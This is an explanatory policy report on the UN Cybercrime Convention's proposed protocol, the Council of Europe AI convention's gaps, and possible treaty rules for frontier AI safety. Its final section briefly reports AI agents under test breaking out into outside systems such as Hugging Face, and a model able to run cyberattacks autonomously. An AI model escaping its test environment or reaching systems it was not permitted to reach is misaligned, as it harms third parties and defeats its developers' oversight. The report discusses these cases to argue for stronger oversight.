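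The resulting treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, is narrower than Russia wanted. At the final negotiating session in summer 2024, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the text left out terrorist and extremist crimes, drug and weapons trafficking, and the involvement of minors in dangerous unlawful acts. Negotiators had also rejected its fallback proposal, a single article listing traditional crimes committed online. The only alternative Russia would accept was a protocol, and it wanted the General Assembly's resolution to provide for one. It added that Western delegations had suggested early in the talks that such offences could go into a protocol.

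The United Nations General Assembly agreed to the negotiations Russia wanted. Its resolution accompanying the convention gave the drafting committee a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate". The committee is to hold two ten-day sessions, the first in Vienna and the second in New York the following year. An earlier United Nations draft had called for the first session within a year of the convention's adoption, but the final text set it for two years after.

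The convention makes a protocol hard to adopt quickly. Under Article 62, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the convention must have at least 60 parties before they can consider adopting one. So far only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam have ratified the convention. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt a protocol by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, so 21 parties could block it if 60 voted.

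Only parties can vote, so a government that wants to stop a broad protocol has a reason to ratify the convention. This applies to Russia too. According to Meduza, its parliament was due to receive the convention for ratification, with reservations, by the end of 2026.

### What Russia wants to add

Russia submitted a draft protocol in June 2026. Grigory Lukyantsev, a foreign ministry official, described its aims that November, according to *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), a report from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Besides the crimes that Russia had listed in 2024, he mentioned human trafficking, organising mass unrest, unlawfully accessing personal data, rehabilitating Nazism, justifying genocide and using AI for unlawful purposes. Russia's Prosecutor General's Office also wants the convention to define AI-related terms, according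 to РАПСИ's *Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026).

The draft also has a catch-all provision for other intentional unlawful acts committed through computer systems, if they cause substantial harm, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). Russian officials had earlier expected the protocol to contain only additional offences, according to a document on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh. Anjum and Abdalla report that the proposals now extend to electronic surveillance and to undercover operations online, which the Second Protocol leaves out.

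China's own list includes online gambling, intellectual property offences and intentionally spreading false information with AI. It would also allow companies to be held liable for providing advertising, technical support or payment services if they should have known that criminals were using them.

Russia's strongest argument is that these crimes cross borders and do serious harm. It cited the March 2024 attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, which it said the attackers had prepared using digital technology. It argued that there was no universal legal mechanism for co-operating against such attacks.

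The convention already provides for states to share electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Murder and most terrorist offences qualify without a protocol. A protocol would require its parties to make the listed conduct a crime.

### What critics fear

The critics worry mainly about free speech. Governments disagree about what "extremism" means, and CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* warns that a treaty offence could therefore cause disputes over free expression and be misused politically. Russia's offence of "rehabilitation of Nazism" also covers knowingly false statements about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. The First Protocol's offence of genocide denial is much narrower because it covers only events that an international court has established.

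Suppose a journalist uses an email account with a company in state B to publish an article that state A considers extremist. State A asks state B for her account records. Under the convention, B can refuse because the article is not a crime in B, or because it believes A is punishing her for her political opinions. If both states joined a protocol that made extremism an offence, B would lose the first ground and have to rely on the second.

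If B stayed out of the protocol, nothing would change for the journalist. The direct risk is so greatest for people in states that join, including states that accept the speech offences to get help with online fraud. Democracies that dislike the text can protect their own residents by not joining, but they cannot stop other governments from citing a UN treaty to justify repressive domestic laws.

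Critics also doubt that AI needs its own offences. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention does not depend on particular technologies. Someone who uses AI to imitate the voice of a victim's relative and obtain money can be prosecuted for fraud. China's proposed offence is different because much false information is legal when a person writes it, so it would create a new restriction on speech for people who use AI.

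Several governments want a narrower protocol or none. The United States called the discussion premature because the convention is not in force and nobody has tested it, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador broadly support a protocol but want limits on it, and Brazil opposes adding offences that lack enough international agreement. The United Kingdom proposed asking first whether the convention is insufficient and then whether other treaties already fill the gap. This sensible test would exclude much of Russia's list but allow a narrow offence if states could show they needed one.

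### What the January 2027 meeting is to decide

According to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН*, the committee is due to meet in Vienna from 18 January. It cannot adopt a protocol, but it has to consider whether one is needed, which offences could attract enough agreement and what safeguards should accompany them.

In January 2026 the committee failed to agree on rules of procedure for the conference of the convention's parties. According to Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, the main dispute was over access for civil society, companies and other outsiders. The EU, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted broad access, while Russia and the African Group wanted strict vetting. The African Group rejected the chair's final compromise. The UN was so short of money that Vietnam had to pay for some of the interpreting.

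Tennant expected talks on a protocol to wait until the committee settled these rules, but Russian officials have announced that negotiations will begin in January. If the committee takes up the rules first and deadlocks again, it may have little time for Russia's draft. The mandate's second session would then be in 2028.

### How the four protocols compare

| | Cloning protocol | First Protocol | Second Protocol | Proposed UN protocol |
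|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ban on one technique | Racist and xenophobic acts | Electronic evidence | More offences, perhaps police powers |
| Time to prepare | Under 11 months from the news about Dolly | 13 months from the first meeting | 56 months from the start of negotiations | First session due in January 2027 |
| From opening to entry into force | 37 months | 37 months | More than 54 months so far | Not yet open |
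| Share of the parent treaty's parties that have joined | About four-fifths | 46% | 5% | None |
| Parent treaty when the protocol opened | Not in force | Not in force | In force for almost 18 years | Not in force in late 2026 |

The cloning protocol and the First Protocol both opened before their parent treaties were in force, which weakens the American objection that a protocol to the UN convention is premature. States did not need experience with the Oviedo Convention to decide that they opposed human cloning. The objection is stronger against a protocol that creates new investigative powers. The Second Protocol's drafters had years of evidence about where mutual assistance had failed, and nobody yet has such evidence about the UN convention.

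The cloning protocol was quick to draft because hardly any government wanted to defend human cloning, and because the drafters left out embryo research, on which governments disagreed. Russia's draft, by contrast, concentrates on offences that negotiators have already rejected. The First Protocol also revived a rejected offence, but most Council of Europe governments supported it and the United States could stay out. Russia may find it harder to win the support of two-thirds of the UN convention's parties.

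The high share for the cloning protocol partly reflects who had joined the Oviedo Convention. The states with the strongest objections to the convention stayed out of it, so they could not join the protocol and do not lower the percentage. Britain supported the ban but is not a party to the protocol.

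## What does the AI convention cover, and how could a protocol be added to it?

The AI convention, like the Oviedo Convention, is a human-rights treaty. It requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does much less about how companies develop frontier models. States can choose how to deal with private companies, need not apply the convention to national security, and have few duties concerning unreleased systems. An additional protocol could go further on most of these points without amending the convention, and governments could start drafting one before the convention is in force.

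### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers frontier models but does not make them a separate category.

The convention applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, from design to retirement, if they could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures based on principles such as human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision. Each party must also have at least one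 independent mechanism to oversee compliance.

A state can often comply with the convention through laws it already has, which is why the text reads "adopt or maintain". The Council of Europe (2024) explained in its commentary that the convention creates no new human rights. It helps states apply their existing obligations to AI.

Some suggestions in the commentary resemble frontier safety measures. Human oversight of systems that make or shape decisions about people's rights should, where appropriate, include operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". Testing may include giving independent auditors access to a system. But these suggestions are not binding, and they are meant to protect individuals rather than to address dangerous capabilities.

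### How governments negotiated it

A Council of Europe committee studied the options in 2020 and suggested a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves the details to states. It argued that detailed rules might be premature, that more states would accept general ones, and that rigid regulation could obstruct innovation. A second body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text from 2022 to March 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including Canada, Japan and the United States, took part.

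The Council of Europe keeps the negotiating positions confidential, but two studies have reconstructed part of the negotiations. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that the level of protection fell as the talks went on. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, interviewed seven people, including a government negotiator, a European Commission representative and two members of the CAI's bureau. The interviews suggest why the drafts changed, but they depend on the recollections of a few participants.

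The CAI admitted 68 representatives of civil society and industry as observers, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

### Private companies

Each party "shall apply" the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the commentary, these measures can be voluntary and need not include new legislation.

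Suppose a company offers a chatbot to the public and also runs a version that decides benefit claims for a ministry. The convention applies in full to the ministry's version. For the public chatbot, the state can impose binding rules or choose something as light as a voluntary code. Private companies build most frontier models, so the convention's effect on those models depends largely on which option each state chooses.

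Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the declarations of three signatories. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, a 2024 law regulating AI. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. A party can change its declaration at any time, and the drafters expected states that chose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved.

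The first draft, published in June 2022, applied to both public and private actors. The July 2023 draft dropped that scope, and Hoxtell's interviews help explain why. American negotiators insisted that they could accept binding rules only for government use of AI, because Congress had not passed a law letting the administration regulate companies more widely. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies unless a state opted out. The American position prevailed, but the Commission secured the duty to make a declaration.

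Hoxtell goes too far in describing the result as an exemption for most private-sector activity, because every party has a binding duty to address the risks that companies create. But a government that relies on companies' own promises could argue that it has fulfilled that duty.

### National security and defence

A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still be consistent with international law and respect the country's democratic institutions. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention.

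A party may apply the convention to its intelligence services, but the convention does not cover its armed forces. The drafters took the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps national defence outside the organisation's work. States could agree on a protocol covering intelligence agencies, but one on military AI would probably exceed the Council of Europe's powers.

The security exception depends on the activity, not the technology. If a company sells the same model to an intelligence agency and to the public, the exception covers only the agency's security work. The convention also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

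The United States wanted the stricter text, which would have covered national security. According to Hoxtell, its officials argued that this would keep out governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, unless they accepted limits on their security agencies. The European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to negotiate on national security, which they were also keeping out of the AI Act. The United States eventually gave way. Campaigners did help secure the wording on international law and democratic institutions.

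A protocol that covered security uses could therefore meet resistance from European governments, even those that strongly support regulating companies.

### Research before release

The most important exemption for frontier safety is in Article 3(3). The convention "shall not apply to research and development activities" on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A frontier model can be dangerous before its release if, for example, someone steals it or it damages other people's computers during a test.

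If a company tested an unreleased model on computers with internet access, and the model could break into a hospital's records, the test could interfere with patients' privacy, so the exemption would not apply. If the company ran the same test on isolated computers with invented data, the exemption would probably apply, even if the test showed that the model was good at breaking into hospital records.

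Once a system is available for use, it should in principle comply with the convention, and the commentary extends this to how the system was designed and developed. A government could then examine how the company built the system, but it would be too late to prevent harm during development.

The convention also does not define "made available for use". A company that gives a new model only to its own staff could argue that it is still doing research, and a regulator could reply that the staff are users. The definition matters if companies use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

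Even where the exemption applies, Article 25 requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks in research and in the private sector. One government could therefore use the convention to warn another about an unreleased model, but the article does not require the company developing it to tell its own government first.

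Hoxtell found less conflict over research than over companies or national security. Civil society groups wanted clear obligations at every stage, and some called for compulsory impact assessments when developers design a system. Most officials feared that this would stifle innovation, and thought that risks to human rights arise mainly when people use a system. This view about risk is reasonable for recruitment software, which cannot reject real applicants until an employer uses it, but weaker for a model that can act on its own while its developer is still testing it.

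### Risk management, bans and moratoria

Article 16 requires each party to have measures for the "identification, assessment, prevention and mitigation of risks". These measures must include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes.

Article 16 could cover catastrophic risks. For example, a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten the right to life. But the article does not specify which tests a developer must run or which results should prevent a release. It also requires states to take account of a system's "context and intended use", which is difficult for a general-purpose model because it has no single intended use and its worst effects may come from uses its developer tried to prevent.

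The fourth paragraph has attracted attention because it mentions bans. Each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" or other measures for "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides which uses are incompatible and what to do about them, so it could carry out the assessment, ban nothing and still comply. The paragraph concerns uses of AI, so it does not require a government to consider whether a company should train a particular model.

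The commentary advises states to consider banning a use only if it poses an unacceptable risk, and to review bans so they can lift them if the risk falls.

The first draft went further and, according to Stoyanova, distinguished systems with significant risks from those with unacceptable ones. Some unacceptable risks would have led directly to a ban, and others to a full or partial ban if no other measure could reduce them. The draft also provided for national supervisory authorities, whose procedures could have ended in a ban. The negotiators removed the risk levels and this power to ban in the next draft, published in February 2023. Stoyanova could not document the reasons because the talks were confidential.

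### Was the compromise worth it?

The main argument for the compromise is that it made the convention acceptable to more states. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of France, Germany and Spain, preferred wide participation to a more ambitious treaty that few countries outside Europe would join. They gave up little at home because the AI Act would apply there anyway. The United States made clear that it would not sign a treaty that regulated companies directly, and it signed after the compromise. General principles may also last longer than detailed rules, since states can apply them to technologies the drafters did not foresee.

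Stoyanova adds that general duties are not necessarily weaker than detailed ones. Her example is software that helps officials decide asylum claims. The AI Act lists asylum as a sensitive area, but the software can be exempt from the strictest rules if, for instance, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The convention has no list of high-risk systems, so there is no such classification for the software's developers to avoid.

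This is a good argument about asylum software, but it does not help much with frontier models. Stoyanova limited her comparison to the AI Act's rules for classifying high-risk systems. The Act separately imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the convention has no equivalent.

Campaigners argued that most risks to human rights come from how companies design and use AI. Hoxtell concluded that the convention's treatment of companies and national security leaves gaps in its coverage of some of the uses that most affect people's rights. Despite this compromise, the United States has signed the convention but not yet ratified it, and Hoxtell considers ratification under the Trump administration highly unlikely.

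So far, negotiators have given up stronger rules and gained mostly signatures in return. That trade would look better if later protocols added specific duties, because states could then accept the principles without having to settle every dispute at once.

### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

The convention is not yet in force, although several websites state that it is. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) gave the same figures in September and called the EU the convention's first party, but the EU is not bound until the convention enters into force.

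The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. The other 20 signatories are:

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
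| Non-members (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |

If the four necessary ratifications took place in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. It has been open for signature for 27 months. The Budapest Convention took 31 months to enter into force, so the delay is not unusual. Switzerland is among the countries discussing ratification.

### Who could start and adopt a protocol

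The preamble recognises that the convention "may be supplemented by further instruments to address specific issues". Frontier AI safety could be one of these issues. A preamble does not create a procedure for adding a protocol, but this one makes it hard to argue that a protocol would conflict with the convention's design.

The CAI's original mandate also left room for more than one treaty, but it did not commit anyone to write additional instruments. The Committee of Ministers asked for a framework that "can be composed of" a general binding instrument setting out common principles. The Council of Europe's later list of what the CAI had to deliver contained the convention, a non-binding method for assessing AI's effects on human rights (HUDERIA) and a promotional event. The CAI's mandate ended in 2025. Its successor is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET),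 according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page.

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties. One of the Conference's tasks is "considering the possible supplementation to or amendment of this Convention". It could discuss and recommend a protocol, and the Committee of Ministers would then decide whether to have one drafted and adopted. Hoxtell describes the Conference as potentially adopting protocols or amendments itself, but the convention does not give it that power.

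If all 46 member states voted, adoption would take 31 votes. The 27 EU countries would need four others to join them. The United States, Canada and Japan would have no vote, although the Committee of Ministers could invite them to negotiate, as it did for the convention.

The Conference of the Parties could also issue recommendations on how to interpret the convention. It might, for example, recommend treating a model as "made available for use" once a company's staff use it for ordinary work. Like the T-CY's guidance notes, such a recommendation would not be binding, although the parties would have to consider it in good faith. A recommendation could clarify the research exemption but not remove it.

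### Why not amend the convention?

As in the Budapest Convention, an amendment needs the acceptance of every party. That would be easiest to get soon after the convention enters into force. If it had five parties then, only those five would have to accept, and states that had signed but not ratified could not veto the amendment. If the parties deleted the research exemption, the new rule would apply to every state that joined later. But some signatories might then decide not to ratify, and any one of the five parties, including the EU, could block the amendment.

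The commentary describes the amendment procedure as mainly for minor changes and suggests "amending protocols" for major ones, where the Budapest Convention's drafters had mentioned additional protocols. The difference could cause confusion, because an amending protocol, like an amendment, would generally need every party's agreement. But the commentary does not rule out an additional protocol. The preamble refers to supplementing the convention, and the article on the Conference of the Parties mentions supplementation separately from amendment.

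Article 22 also supports an additional protocol, because it leaves parties free to grant "a wider measure of protection" than the convention requires. The commentary applies this to future international treaties as well as national law. A protocol could therefore cover unreleased models in the states that joined it, even though the convention exempts most research on them.

An AI protocol would need its own article on scope, stating which companies and stages of development it covered. The First Protocol to the Budapest Convention imports many of that convention's provisions. If an AI protocol did the same with Article 3 of the AI convention, it might bring in the exemptions it was meant to avoid. The protocol could also set its own rules on reservations. The AI convention permits only one, for federal states whose central government cannot impose some of the duties on its regions.

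Only states can join the Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention. If an AI protocol had the same rule and was open only to parties to the AI convention, the EU could not join, and its 27 member countries could join only after individually joining the convention. The simplest solution would be to let the EU itself join the protocol, as the convention does.

### Could drafting begin before the convention is in force?

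Drafting of a protocol could begin now. The Conference of the Parties does not exist yet, but the convention does not require the Committee of Ministers to get its approval before ordering work on a new treaty. The cloning protocol and the First Protocol both opened for signature before their parent conventions were in force.

CDNET would be an obvious choice to draft a protocol. The Council of Europe has made it "custodian" of the convention until the Conference of the Parties exists. That role involves tracking and promoting signatures and ratifications, so the Committee of Ministers would probably have to instruct it separately to prepare a draft.

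If the protocol followed the Council of Europe's model clauses, only parties to the convention could join it. Slow ratification of the convention would therefore delay the protocol, even if governments agreed on the protocol's text quickly.

One reason to wait before negotiating a protocol is that governments do not yet know how the convention works in practice. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining. If the convention entered into force in April 2027, the first reports might not arrive until 2029. Those reports could show whether voluntary measures for companies are enough. A second negotiation might also distract governments from ratifying the convention, or lead some to delay ratifying until they see what the protocol would add.

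But governments can already see the exemption for unreleased systems in the convention's text, without any reports. The Second Protocol took more than four years from the start of negotiations to its opening for signature. If an AI protocol took as long and governments waited for the first reports in 2029, it would not open until about 2033. It is therefore better to start preparatory work early, provided that governments keep the protocol separate from the convention's ratification, so that a dispute over frontier models does not delay both.

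## What might a protocol on frontier AI safety contain?

No government, Council of Europe body or scholar appears to have proposed a frontier safety protocol to the AI convention. This section therefore infers what one might contain from proposals for other AI treaties and from rules that developers already follow. EU and Californian law already contain most of the duties it would need, but they regulate models that companies are still testing much less. That gap mattered in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

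### How close the Council of Europe has come

The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has come closest. In 2024 it welcomed the draft convention but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". In a resolution of 24 June 2026, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, PACE asked governments to consider red lines for certain technologies and a moratorium on developing "super AI", meaning AI that would surpass human abilities and might escape human control. It also asked all states to consider creating a multilateral body to oversee AI. On the convention itself, it asked mainly for more ratifications and better co-ordination.

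Two days later, in *Quantum technologies and artificial intelligence*, Cottier, Åberg and colleagues (2026) asked the Assembly to examine whether existing law, including the AI convention, can deal with AI risks that quantum computers may amplify. Their motion commits only the 23 members who signed it. A report on that question could recommend a protocol, but the signatories did not ask for one.

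An earlier Council of Europe draft of the AI convention's preamble referred to future instruments on the use of AI "in specific sectors". The final wording, "specific issues", suits a frontier protocol better because general-purpose models do not belong to any one sector.

### A new convention with a safety protocol

The most detailed plan for a safety protocol would attach it to a proposed new treaty rather than the Budapest Convention. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes a global convention that would set shared objectives, with separate protocols that states could negotiate and sign one at a time. The paper lists nine possible protocols and gives early priority to one on AI safety, which would cover the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human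 control over AI.

States that joined the safety protocol would have three main duties. They could not allow anyone under their control to develop or use AI that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety. They would have to enforce common standards on AI developers and on companies that supply computing power. They would also have to co-operate with verification, including monitoring of relevant facilities.

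The rules for a particular system would depend on its risk:

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which may require outside safety tests and strong cybersecurity |
| Tolerable | Only an international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until adequate controls exist |

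Cass-Beggs and colleagues did not put numbers on these levels, but they pointed to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. They conceded that methods for estimating the risk of an AI system are still immature, and proposed that regulators use the most cautious estimate in a reasonable range. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe anywhere between one in a million and one in 1,000, regulators would act on one in 1,000. This would give developers a reason to improve the science, but also make the definition of "reasonable" contentious, since a single pessimistic estimate could stop a project.

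Five bodies would run the system: a political council to set the thresholds, a scientific commission, an agency to write standards and monitor compliance, the joint laboratory, and an adjudicator for disputes. A core group of states could start without the rest. The paper acknowledges that some of the technology for checking how companies use computing power is not ready, and that nobody has worked out how to persuade states to accept the constraints.

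A Council of Europe protocol could copy the three duties and the idea of graduated rules. The joint laboratory is a much bigger commitment, because governments would have to pay for it and stop their own companies from competing with it.

### The conditional treaty and its rivals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and adds a new one. The new proposal uses a compute threshold, measured in the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers of models above the threshold would face audits of the model, their information security and their governance. A governance audit could resemble International Atomic Energy Agency visits to nuclear plants, where inspectors read procedures and interview staff about safety. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) would oversee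 the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Their review also covers schemes by Miotti and Wasil, by Trager and colleagues, by the campaign group PauseAI and by Tolga Bilge:

| Scheme | Threshold (training operations) | Main rule above it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10²¹ | Developers must meet security and other requirements | A new organisation under a UN treaty |
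| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | 10²⁴ | States enforce common standards and restrict AI trade with states that do not | A new organisation that certifies states |
| PauseAI, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Development depends on the results of safety tests | An international AI safety agency |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint laboratory may build the model, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ | An international commission |

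Fixed thresholds can quickly go out of date. Bilge's upper limit would prohibit today's leading models, and Miotti and Wasil's threshold would cover many models that are far behind the frontier.

Other writers have focused on the form of an agreement. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favoured a broad framework convention with specific duties where states already agree. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas also advised negotiators to list the planned protocols at the start, with timetables. The AI convention has no such list, so supporters of a safety protocol would first have to persuade governments to negotiate one. The NYU Center on International Cooperation (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, suggested a single framework with annexes. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation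 to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, argued for a new organisation led by the EU.

Some researchers doubt that any treaty is feasible soon and would rather strengthen existing institutions and voluntary standards. A protocol to the AI convention would partly address their doubt, because the general principles and a forum for the parties would already be in place, but the protocol would still need ratification.

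### Existing rules that a protocol could copy

The two main laws to draw on are the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Together with some voluntary steps companies took in 2026, these laws offer a model for every part of a protocol.

| Part | Rule to copy | What a protocol would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI Act: more than 10²⁵ training operations; SB 53: more than 10²⁶ | One definition for all parties |
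| Evaluation and risk management | AI Act: test models, including by simulated attacks, and reduce serious risks | Minimum tests before and during internal use |
| Incident reporting | SB 53: 15 days, or 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury | A wider definition of an incident, and a way to inform other governments |
| Security | AI Act: adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Measures to keep a model inside its test environment |
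| Halting work | OpenAI's voluntary pause of August 2026 | A legal duty, with an outside authority deciding when work can resume |
| Inspection | AI Act: the European Commission can evaluate models and appoint independent experts | Access to unreleased models |
| Updating thresholds | AI Act: the Commission can change the threshold | A procedure that binds several states |

Under the European Commission's proposal, the EU would implement the AI convention only through the AI Act and related laws, according to CADE's *EU moves to ratify international treaty on artificial intelligence and human rights*. A protocol that repeated the Act would therefore require little new EU law. It would also achieve less than a broader one, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

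### Defining a frontier model

Compute is a convenient starting point because it depends on large numbers of physical chips, which governments can count, and because it tends to rise with a model's abilities. But that relationship is approximate, and better training methods weaken it. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years. It would then fall below both the Californian and the EU thresholds but be just as dangerous.

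A protocol could set a default training threshold of 10²⁵ operations and let its parties add smaller models that show dangerous abilities in tests. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate models this way. The duties should begin during training. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) pointed out that the most capable models are often unreleased, and urged Canada and the EU to demand visibility together.

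The parties would need an easier way to change the number than the convention's amendment procedure, which requires every party to agree. Miotti and Wasil proposed a review at least once a year, and other researchers in the 2025 review wanted one every couple of months. The protocol could put the number in an annex and let a two-thirds majority of its parties change it. Under the Council of Europe's 1989 Anti-Doping Convention, a monitoring group of the parties can similarly revise the list of banned substances. Outvoted states could have a right to object within a few months and keep the old number.

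### What counts as a safe enough model?

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves most of its contents to them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the allegation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. The dispute was partly about whether OpenAI's own safety criteria were clear. A protocol that relied on each company's framework would create the same problem in every country that joined, so it would need some common criteria.

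Common tests also have limits, because small changes in how evaluators phrase a question can change a model's score, and no set of tests can cover every danger. According to the 2025 review, Britain's AI safety institute does not regard its own tests as proof that a model is safe.

Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough that a bad result would justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety before they continue, as companies do in other high-risk industries. They concede that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions, so the evidence would have to come from broader risk assessments.

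A safety case would suit a protocol better than a required test score. In a safety case, the developer identifies the hazards, explains why its precautions are sufficient and supports each step of that argument with evidence. The authority can reject a weak argument even if the model passed every test. Early safety cases would probably argue that a model lacks some dangerous ability, which becomes harder to argue as models improve.

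### Reporting incidents that hurt nobody

SB 53 has clear deadlines, but most of its incident categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. After the Hugging Face break-in, an official from the California office that receives incident reports told a state hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company has since asked California to strengthen the law, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts by their own models days later.

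A protocol could use California's reporting deadlines with a broader trigger, requiring developers to report any case in which a model gained access to outside computers without permission. In a related proposal reported by The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log their models' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Regulators would then be able to see near misses as well as disasters.

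SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Other governments have no right to see these summaries, which the law exempts from public-records requests. The copy of the statute on Counsel Stack names state bodies and the US federal government as recipients of incident reports, but no foreign authorities. A protocol could add foreign authorities as recipients while keeping the law's precautions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

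### Who could stop the work, and who could look inside?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold in the company's safety rules because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place. A protocol could make such pauses compulsory. Developers would name in advance the test results that would make them stop, and could not relax these conditions after seeing the results. An authority would decide when they could resume.

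The argument for a binding duty to halt is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from their safety commitments, according to KQED. The main drawback is that developers have less reason to test thoroughly if a bad result forces them to stop. A duty to halt therefore depends on inspection by outside testers, which would reduce this problem.

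OpenAI allowed a limited inspection after the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment and received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigation excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. A protocol would need to give inspectors the right to choose what they investigate.

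States would also have to decide whose inspectors to trust. Inspecting a model's internal parts may require a security clearance, so an institute might be able to do it only for models developed in its own country. Other parties would then have to accept its results. They are more likely to do so if the protocol sets a common method and lets a foreign expert join the inspection team.

### A protocol that prohibits conduct

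A protocol modelled on the First Protocol of 2003 would require each party to prohibit and punish certain acts, such as running a frontier model without the required safety tests, continuing work after an authority has ordered a halt, or deliberately hiding a serious incident. Each state could enforce these rules at home, even if few others joined. As with the First Protocol, reservations could let some states use civil penalties for less serious breaches.

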